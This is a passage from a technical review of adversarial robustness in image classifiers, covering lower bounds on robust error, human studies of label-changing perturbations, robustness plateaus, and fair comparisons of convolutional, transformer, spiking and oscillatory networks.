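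When the sample is small, a search with more boxes can also fit the training images too closely. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could reach 13.69% of training images but 18.13% of test images. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the true value if the number of images grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of boxes. They used 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, and 40 to the fourth power is 2.56 million, while the dataset has 50,000 training images. The proof concerns the limit and gives no margin of error for a finite dataset. They also chose the number of boxes by its result on the test images, which makes the estimates slightly too low.

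### More than two classes

With ten classes, an attacker may be able to turn three or more images with different labels into the same image, and a classifier can then get at most one of them right. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) extends the calculation to such groups, which contain at most one image per class. Under an l-infinity budget, the attacker can turn a whole group into the same image whenever every two of its members are within $2\varepsilon$. The images reachable from each member form an axis-aligned box, and such boxes all share a point if every two of them overlap.

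Each of the $n$ images has a weight of $1/n$, which the method divides among the groups that contain it. A single image also counts as a group. If $w_g \ge 0$ is the weight of group $g$, the least possible error is

$$1-\min_w \sum_g w_g \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{g \ni z} w_g = \frac{1}{n} \ \text{for every image } z$$

If an attacker can merge all three images from three different classes, the single group of three has a weight of 1/3, and the lowest possible error is 2/3.

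With 100 images in each of ten classes, there are 450,000 possible pairs, 120 million triples and more than $10^{20}$ groups of all sizes. García Trillos and colleagues therefore leave out groups above a chosen size. In the example with three images, using only pairs gives each pair a weight of 1/6 and lowers the least error from 2/3 to 1/2. Leaving out groups can make the result too low but never too high, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

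They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class. Limiting groups to two images gave almost the same result as allowing three when the minimum error was below about 30%. Conflicts between three classes therefore matter little at moderate budgets, at least in samples this small. A sample of 100 images per class is even less likely to contain close pairs than the two-class study's sample of 2,000 per class.

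These bounds count errors, whereas networks usually train on cross-entropy. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, derive the corresponding bound for cross-entropy and several other losses. Let $p_z$ be the probability that the classifier guarantees to the correct label of image $z$ anywhere in its box. The least possible average loss is

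$$\min_p\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_z \log p_z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{z\in g} p_z \le 1 \ \text{for every group } g$$

In the made-up set of six images at a budget of 0.1, the best solution gives A1 a probability of 1/3, A2 and B1 1/2 each, B2 and B3 2/3 each, and A3 a probability of 1, for an average loss of about 0.55. A classifier that assigned zero probability to the labels of A1 and B1 would still make the fewest possible errors, but its cross-entropy would be infinite.

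García Trillos and García Trillos report tighter lower bounds on cross-entropy than the older error-counting results give. These bounds still depend on close pairs in the sample. At 8/255, no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are close enough for an attacker to turn both into the same image, so every $p_z$ can equal 1 and the least possible cross-entropy on the training set is zero.

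## When a permitted change alters what people see

Robust accuracy assumes that every permitted change to an image leaves its correct label the same, but two experiments with human judges found that the label sometimes changes. When it does, robust accuracy counts the network as wrong for giving the new label and right for keeping the old one. This can happen even though, at the usual budgets, an attacker cannot turn two MNIST or CIFAR-10 images of different classes into the same image. An altered image can look like another class without matching any image in the dataset.

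| | People still see the old class | People see a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Network keeps the old label | counts as a success, and is right | counts as a success, but is wrong |
| Network gives the new label | counts as a failure, and is wrong | counts as a failure, but is right |

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a fault they call excessive invariance, in which a network keeps its old label for an image after a change makes people see a different digit.

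### Turning one digit into another

Their automated attack does not use a network's gradients or predictions. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, it works as follows.

1. Take training images of a different digit and make copies with small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size, which leave the digit readable. The attack always pairs a 1, for example, with a 7 or a 4.
2. Choose the copy $x_t$ that is closest to the original $x$.
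3. Move every pixel towards its value in that copy, by at most the budget:

$$x'_i = x_i + \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(x_{t,i}-x_i\big)$$

The new digit appears in faint grey strokes while parts of the old one fade. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that kept the change to each pixel within the budget.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the judges chose the same new digit. The judges agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on each of the other two.

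| Method | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

A classifier that always agrees with people would change its label on the successful images, and the usual measure would count each change as a failure. Given these results, its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 could be at most about 79%, with a sampling margin of eight points. Yet Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network with 93.32% certified accuracy at this budget. The certificate can be mathematically correct, but such a network almost certainly keeps the old label on some images in which people would see another digit.

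### Robust networks that ignore the new digit

Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks with the human judges, using only the altered images that people read as a different digit. In the table, ABS is a defence that classifies a digit by how well a generative model of each class reproduces it, and Binary-ABS is the version for binarised images. The accuracy columns give the usual measure, and the agreement columns show how often the network gave the digit that people saw.

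| Network | Accuracy under attack, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Accuracy under attack, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often at both budgets. The samples are small, apparently 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so the 33% at 0.3 is only seven images. But further tests showed the same pattern among networks trained with PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed less with people, and even training budgets below 0.1 reduced agreement.

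A network can also be too sensitive to some changes and too invariant to others at the same budget. A network trained with PGD at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under attack at 0.3, and it agreed with people less often than the undefended network did on images altered by 0.3 or more.

A certified network can still disagree with people about what an altered image shows. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* produced an MNIST network with 87% certified accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

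Thresholding probably explains much of why networks can ignore visible changes to MNIST images. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so a network can round its inputs, which removes the faint grey strokes that people notice. Having mostly black or white pixels also makes MNIST easy to defend.

Excessive invariance does not reduce clean accuracy, because MNIST contains centred, upright digits and few images like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical example, simplified here. One feature is 0.5 or −0.5 and determines the true class. Another is 1 or −1 and happens to match the class in 99% of the dataset's images. A classifier that uses only the second feature has 99% accuracy under any attack with a budget below 1, although shifting the first feature by just over 0.5 changes the true class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a feature of the second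 kind. It helps to identify an 8, even after changes of 0.4, but people do not define an 8 that way.

Rotating and shifting the training images made PGD-trained networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Where the plateau near 90% comes from

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because no other image dataset had strongly robust networks in 2020. For CIFAR-10, they cited earlier work that had reliably fooled people with changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues later tested people at the usual budget, after their scaling formula had predicted that robust accuracy would never reach 100%.

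For synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula with its fitted values is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. Using ten times as many weights reduces the first term by 42%, and ten times as many images reduce the second by 41%. A separate line, fitted to the trained networks, converts the loss to accuracy under attack:

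$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited weights and images, only the 0.48 remains, and the accuracy is 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90.

Real generators produce imperfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the difference with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero if synthetic and real images have the same statistics. The constant then becomes

$$0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

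Their best generator has an FID of 1.65, which raises the constant to 0.56 and lowers the plateau to about 84%. For the network that leads RobustBench with 73.71%, the three terms of the predicted loss are roughly 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. A larger network and more images of the same quality could therefore remove only about a fifth of that loss.

The plateau is less certain than the formula suggests. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a constant of 0.52, which converts to a plateau of about 87%. Both figures are extrapolations to losses well below those of the trained networks. They also refer to accuracy under 40-step PGD, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack. All the networks were WideResNets trained the same way, and a different design might have a lower constant. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise found that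 each doubling of the training set improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 less than the one before, but diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling below 100%.

### People and 2,629 attacked photographs

To find out why some loss remains, which the constant in the formula does not explain, Bartoldson and colleagues tested the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which the top network had failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the original versions.

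The human participants correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images on average, around 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. GPT-4 correctly classified 44% of the attacked images. If people classified the other 7,371 images in the test set correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

That match may be partly a coincidence. The people also misclassified about 11% of the original versions, which accounts for roughly three of the 9.5 percentage points of error. Many of these photographs were evidently already difficult, since the network had misclassified 632 of them without an attack. The 90.46% also doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them, because this attack targeted the network.

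Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, 27.7% of those shown and 7.3% of the full test set. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, the attack had made a photograph of a horse look like a dog. The other invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

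| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Top network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images closes little of the gap between the network and people, because the network also failed on 1,902 images that the judges could still recognise. The judges saw only images on which the network had failed, so nobody checked whether some of its 7,371 successes also looked like another class. The study therefore could not detect excessive invariance.

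Attacks used in training can also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like a mixture of a horse and a dog after ten-step PGD. Adversarial training on such an image teaches the network to ignore a change that people can see.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Three judges from the research team are a weak basis for a general estimate, and the later evidence at 8/255 is informal. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled "Ensemble everything everywhere" within that budget. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly chose the same classes as the network, labeling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Fort had selected both images and gives no vote counts, so the test shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

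Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still assume that changes at 8/255 do not fool people, but they compared networks with natural images without using a pixel budget. Starting from random noise, they altered images until a network assigned them to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, then estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, but even the most robust had about 250. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget therefore seems to track a broader similarity to human vision, though the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

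Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested 60 people on 1,008 generated images, each of which two robust ImageNet networks classified differently. The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be near 50%, because each image offered two classes and the two networks chose different ones. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were made without a pixel budget, so the study shows that robust networks differ from people but not that 4/255 is too large for ImageNet.

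*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) considers large changes to an image that leave the network's label the same. The paper calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against these large ones. Results on MNIST from Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such robustness can make a network more vulnerable to them.

### Smaller budgets, individual budgets or the same box

The case for a smaller budget is strong on MNIST, where a change of 0.3 altered how people read at least a fifth of the digits. The experiment cannot show which smaller budget would be safe, because the judges saw no l-infinity changes smaller than 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a smaller budget would exclude some of the 727 invalid images but would also miss errors on the 1,902 images that people could still recognise.

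Another option is a separate budget for each image, just below the smallest change that makes people see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\|_\infty : \text{people see a different class in } x+\delta\}$$

This value is hard to find. At a budget of 0.4, the automated attack changed what people saw in 37% of digits and the manual one did so in 88%, so an automated search would often set the budget too high. Even the correct value would exclude larger harmless changes, such as noise that people can easily ignore.

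Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance that avoids this problem completely is as hard as classifying images perfectly. With such a measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every other image correctly.

Researchers can instead check the images after an attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people classified photographs covered with geometric masks and were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level, so those attacks had mostly preserved the labels. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the CIFAR-10 test. Their own network misclassified all 727 of these images, so removing them can only raise its score, while another network might have classified some of them correctly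 and would lose those successes. For a fair comparison, people would need to check the attacked images for each network.

A fixed l-infinity bound remains useful on CIFAR-10 while scores are well below the plateau. The top network and the 2017 network differ by almost 30 points, about four times the share of test images judged invalid, so invalid images are unlikely to explain the difference. As scores approach 90%, networks could improve by ignoring changes that people can see. The best MNIST networks at a bound of 0.3 have already passed the equivalent point, so comparing their scores with CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 overstates how much better the MNIST networks match human judgement.

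## Comparing convolutional networks, transformers and other model families

Nearly all the networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are convolutional. They compute features from small neighbourhoods of pixels and combine them layer by layer into features of larger regions. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the image into square patches and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them. Some researchers have claimed that convolutional networks are more robust, and others that transformers are. But networks from different families usually differ in training data, size and training recipe too, and these differences can change robust accuracy by more than the gap between the families.

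### A tie on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

The best transformer on RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard is XCiT-L12, with 57.58% robust accuracy at 8/255. The table also lists four WideResNets, which are convolutional.

| Network | Extra real images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-L12 | yes | 91.73% | 57.58% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | no | 86.03% | 57.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | no | 85.66% | 57.61% |
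| WideResNet-28-10, pre-trained (2019) | yes | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |

XCiT-L12 looks as robust as the two WideResNets trained without extra images, and it is about six points more accurate on clean images. But the WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images has nearly the same clean accuracy as XCiT-L12 and is eight points more robust. The pre-trained WideResNet-28-10, which also used extra images, is almost three points less robust than XCiT-L12. Whether the transformer is more robust therefore depends on which WideResNet it is compared with. Comparing only entries with extra data would not show which architecture is more robust, because the leaderboard's extra-data column doesn't show how many images a network used or how similar they were to CIFAR-10.

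The leaderboard also lists neither the number of weights nor the input resolution. Among WideResNets trained without extra images, larger networks are hardly more robust, so matching the number of weights would change little. Resolution, however, can change the attack. Some networks enlarge a CIFAR-10 image from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. The attacker can change 3,072 values if the enlargement counts as part of the model, but 150,528 if the attack perturbs the enlarged image, with the same limit of 8/255 on each value.

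Model families can also use different pixel scales, so a reported perturbation budget may need converting. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) notes that the standard preprocessing for MobileNet, a small convolutional network, rescales pixels from [0, 255] to [−1, 1].

### Vision transformers at 74.97%

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the same 50 million synthetic images that an earlier group had used for WideResNets (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). At a perturbation bound of 8/255, their largest network reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, compared with 71.07% and 42.67% for the best WideResNets they compared it with. In the table, the number after the slash in a model's name is the patch size, so a ViT-B/2 divides a CIFAR-10 image into 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels.

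| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Most of the improvement comes from longer training. Increasing training from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs raised ViT-L/2 by 2.8 points. When both models are trained for 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 beats WideResNet-70-16 by only 0.62 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.07 points, or seven images, on CIFAR-100. The difference on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance if the two networks' results differ on more than about 1,000 test images.

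ViT-B/2 gets this result with a third as many weights as WideResNet-70-16 and 21.85 billion operations per image, compared with 38.81 billion. ViT-L/2 has about as many weights as the WideResNet but needs more computation. It trained at 3.18 steps per second, compared with 10.34 for ViT-B/2, which suggests about 70 billion operations per image.

The training recipes also differed. Wu and colleagues replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for WideResNets, with a newer one called Lion. With SGD, ViT-B/2 reached only 75.06% clean accuracy. To check whether Lion explained the advantage, they trained a WideResNet-28-10 with it, which scored 67.42% under AutoAttack, against 67.31% with SGD. They also lowered the robustness weight in the TRADES loss from 5, the best value for WideResNets, to 3. At 5, ViT-B/2 scored 70.98%, and its lead over WideResNet-70-16 was half as large.

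The ViT-L/2 paper does not include a WideResNet trained for 10,000 epochs on the same images. The closest comparison is the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which was also trained for 10,000 epochs and scored 73.71%. It used six times as many synthetic images, of better quality, but scored 1.26 points lower than ViT-L/2. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the transformer, although the two training recipes also differed in other ways. The April 2026 copy of the leaderboard does not list ViT-L/2, so the 74.97% comes from the paper's own AutoAttack run.

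Wu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the amount of data. They argue that transformers overfit small datasets because they can fit intricate patterns, and that synthetic images remove this disadvantage. An experiment with ViT-B/2 supports the explanation. After 1,000 epochs of training on real CIFAR-10 images alone, the model had 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 77.16% on clean images. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, the figures rose to 73.77% and 94.40%. The amount of data explains why earlier transformers fell behind, but not why a transformer overtakes a WideResNet trained on the same images.

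In heatmaps of the regions that influence each network most, the transformer's regions cover the whole object, while the WideResNet's lie near its centre. The researchers conclude that the transformer has a more complete understanding of the image. A few heatmaps are weak evidence for this, because they do not show that the wider regions cause the transformer's extra robustness.

### ImageNet at 4/255

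*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bai and colleagues as the first rigorously controlled comparison of convolutional networks and transformers.

*In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* compares a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, trained with the same optimiser, hyperparameters and data augmentation. The two had indistinguishable accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, and earlier claims that transformers were more robust to such attacks rested on unequal training. The transformer still did better on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised photographs.

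More recent networks are much more robust, and two of them, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, are fairly well matched. Swin-B is a transformer whose patches attend mainly to nearby patches, and ConvNeXt-B is a convolutional network that uses some design choices from transformers. Both come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists them among other robust ImageNet models under their RobustBench names, so the perturbation budget is presumably the leaderboard's 4/255.

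| Network | Family | Source of the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | transformer | *A Comprehensive Study* | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | *A Comprehensive Study* | 76.76% | 54.54% |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | mixed | another group, 2023 | 76.62% | 54.66% |
| Swin-B | transformer | another group, 2022 | 74.66% | 38.30% |

Swin-B is 1.62 points more robust than ConvNeXt-B, a difference of 81 of the leaderboard's 5,000 test images. Chance would not explain this gap unless their results differ on over 1,700 images. But another group's Swin-B is 17.86 points less robust than the first, so the training recipe matters about eleven times as much here as the family does. With only one trained network per architecture, retraining both might change even the 1.62-point gap. The families also overlap, since the transformer in the third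 row has a few convolutional layers in place of the initial division of the image into patches.

*EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit for training robust networks, includes a ResNet-50 that is 6.32 and 8.66 points more robust under AutoAttack at 4/255 than ResNet-50s trained with two older, faster methods. *EasyRobust* also reports that adversarially trained transformers do better than convolutional networks, but a difference in training recipe alone could produce such a lead.

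Pre-training can reverse the order of model families. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which ranks networks after adversarial fine-tuning, the top four are convolutional networks that had already undergone adversarial pre-training. The fifth is a DeiT-S with ordinary pre-training, so the ranking does not separate the effect of model family from that of pre-training.

### Changing only the activation function

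An experiment that changes only one component of a network avoids most of these problems. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation function, the nonlinear step that follows each layer. ResNets usually use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Transformers usually use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU.

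Their adjustable functions include a form of Swish, another smooth activation:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

The function's curvature, defined as the largest value of its second derivative, is $\alpha/2$, so a larger $\alpha$ bends the function more sharply around zero. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training method and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

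| Activation | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Adjustable Swish, $\alpha = 14$ | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU changed robust accuracy by only 0.32 points, so this difference between the families probably matters little. The adjustable function gained 3.42 points over ReLU. Robustness peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10, and this held on CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet-28-10 and with two other training methods. Two other adjustable functions with different shapes reached 54.57% and 54.49% at the same curvature of 7, which suggests that curvature matters more than exact shape. But curvature isn't the only factor, because ELU has higher curvature than GELU and scored 8.6 points lower.

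The gain may be smaller than it looks. The search tried up to 50 values of $\alpha$ for each of three shapes, with one training run per setting, while the standard functions had no such tuning. The leaderboard also lists a ResNet-18 from the paper that introduced this training method at 52.48%, 1.1 points above the ReLU network here. A third of the gain over ReLU could come from a weak baseline or from variation between runs.

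Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to a flatter loss surface, where small changes to the weights change the loss less. They found the flattest surfaces at curvatures between 4 and 10, but they measured networks with ordinary training, so the evidence for adversarially trained networks is indirect.

### Spiking networks and their stand-in gradients

ResNets and transformers both have useful gradients, so AutoAttack can test them in the same way, but a spiking neural network has no useful gradients. Each of its units adds up incoming signals over several time steps and outputs a 1, called a spike, when the total exceeds a threshold, and a 0 otherwise. This output is a step function of the total, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. Backpropagation therefore gives no useful gradient with respect to the image.

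Training therefore needs a surrogate gradient, a smooth function in place of the missing derivative. A common choice is

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\big[1+(\pi\alpha u/2)^2\big]}$$

The attacker also uses a surrogate, as in attacks on other defences that contain a step with no derivative. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult. With $\alpha = 2$, the surrogate is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1 from it. With $\alpha = 20$, it is 10 at the threshold and 0.01 at that distance. The sharper curve is closer to the real step but passes almost no gradient through units far from their threshold, while the flatter curve passes a less accurate gradient through every unit. Either error can give the gradient the wrong sign at some pixels, so the attack misses adversarial examples and the network appears more robust than it is.

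*Attacking the Spike* (2022) tried seven surrogate gradients and found that attack success varied widely between them, and none was always the worst. Many evaluations still reuse the one used in training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make a network look more robust than it is, and tries several surrogates on each image until one succeeds.

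Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the surrogate during the attack. For every unit, time step and image, they keep a running average of the distance from the threshold and set

$$\alpha = \frac{\omega}{\text{average of } |u|}$$

With one of their settings, $\omega$ is about 3.07, so a unit that is typically 0.5 from its threshold gets an $\alpha$ of 6, and one that is typically 0.05 away gets 61. This gives each unit the sharpest surrogate that still passes a useful signal. They also replaced Auto-PGD, which had not converged after hundreds of iterations, with a version that adapts the step size for each pixel separately.

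The table compares attack success rates at 8/255 on adversarially trained spiking networks. The old attack is Auto-PGD with the surrogate from training.

| Dataset and network | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard spiking units | 75.38% | 88.44% |
| CIFAR-10, standard units, TRADES training | 66.27% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking units | 78.49% | 98.56% |
| CIFAR-100, standard spiking units | 88.22% | 93.19% |

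Robust accuracy in the first row fell from 25% to 12% if the attack success rates include images that the network already misclassified, and from 19% to 9% if they don't. For the parallel units, it fell to about 1% in both cases. The new figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the attack success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 steps.

The ranking of the older attacks also depended on how many steps they ran. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proposed a surrogate for attackers who cannot see the one used in training. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, this surrogate succeeded on 69.31% of images in the first row's setting, less than the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons favored attacks that make fast early progress, because they stopped at ten steps. Another attack, derived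 for one type of unit, succeeded on 77.22% of images with the standard units but only 44.71% with the parallel ones.

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) finds that some spiking networks are surprisingly robust without any defence, and attributes this to sparse gradients, in which most entries are zero. But if the zeros come from the surrogate gradient that replaces the spike function's derivative, the apparent robustness is gradient masking.

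The low robustness of these spiking networks does not prove that the family is inherently fragile, because their adversarial training used five-step PGD with the same poor gradients and so never exposed them to strong attacks. By contrast, a ResNet-18 with about 51% robust accuracy was both trained and tested with accurate gradients.

### Oscillating units without adversarial training

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, claim high robustness for a network that never trains on attacked images. Its units are oscillators, each a point moving around a circle, with 64 at each location of the network's feature map. At each step, an oscillator turns according to the image, its own learned rotation and the positions of its neighbours. The neighbours are meant to pull a disturbed oscillator back into alignment. The network first learns to predict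 the features of one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the ordinary way.

The network has 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 76.63%, averaged over five training runs. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 50.44%. Both robust accuracies are for a budget of 8/255 and would exceed those of the leaderboard's best adversarially trained networks, with about 1/358 of the training computation. But because the oscillators start from random positions, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models instead of the usual one. This version runs two untargeted forms of Auto-PGD, averages gradients over 20 draws, and leaves out the targeted attack, FAB and Square Attack.

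They ran further attacks separately on CIFAR-10.

| Attack at 8/255 | Oscillators alone | With predictive pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | not reported | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | not reported | 81.81% |
| Images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

Habibi and colleagues argue that the gradients are informative because Square Attack did worse than the white-box attack. But in the last row, images computed on a completely different network fooled the pre-trained oscillators more often than any attack with full access to them, which is a classic sign of misleading gradients. The network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most about 70.6%. It would probably be lower if an image counted as robust only when it withstood every attack, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger adaptive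 attack might lower it further.

Pre-training raised accuracy by 11.65 points under the white-box attack but only 3.54 points under transferred images, so much of its apparent benefit may come from making gradients harder for the attack to use. The oscillators alone show no such reversal, and their 64.98% accuracy would be remarkable for a network without adversarial training if it held under a stronger attack.

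None of the attacks targets the oscillators specifically. Adversarial images computed on a simpler network took seven points off the AutoAttack score of the neural ODE network, whose features also settle towards stable states. When Habibi and colleagues let each oscillator move on a sphere in four dimensions instead of a circle, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They take this as evidence that robustness depends on a narrow range of dynamics. It could also mean that adversarial examples for the circular version are harder to find. An attacker could similarly compute images on the four-dimensional version, whose gradients are clearly useful for attacks, and try them on the circular one, but the paper reports no such test.

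Another simple check would be to run the standard AutoAttack, with all four of its attacks, on a version without random starting positions. That version scored 76.81% under the same two-part attack, so its robustness does not depend on randomness, and the full set could be run on it. The training may also be unstable, since two runs with the same printed settings scored 75.85% and 30.13%. Either an unlisted setting differed or the result varies far more than the main five runs suggest.

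### What to hold fixed and what to adapt

A fair comparison between families needs the same test images and the same perturbation budget, applied at the original resolution and before any rescaling. The networks also need the same real and synthetic training images, including those used for pre-training. Size is harder to match because networks with the same number of weights can require different amounts of computation. Training several sizes from each family and plotting robustness against both weight count and computation would avoid having to choose one measure.

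The optimiser and loss settings should suit each family. If Wu and colleagues had used SGD for both, the transformer would have looked very weak for a reason unrelated to its robustness. Reznik and colleagues avoided this by letting the recipe vary between their four ImageNet networks while keeping the budget, the three-step training attack and the evaluation the same. However, differences between those networks then reflect both recipe and architecture. It is better to equalise tuning effort than settings, so each family should get the same number of trials, with held-out images to choose between them, and several training runs with the chosen settings.

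The attack also has to fit the model. Identical gradient code is a weaker attack on a spiking network than on a ResNet, so using it for both favors the spiking network. An evaluator should tune the surrogate gradient for spiking units, average over any randomness, and add gradient-free and transfer attacks for both networks. These extra attacks would probably change a WideResNet's result by only a fraction of a point, but a single transfer attack has already lowered the oscillatory network's result by six points.
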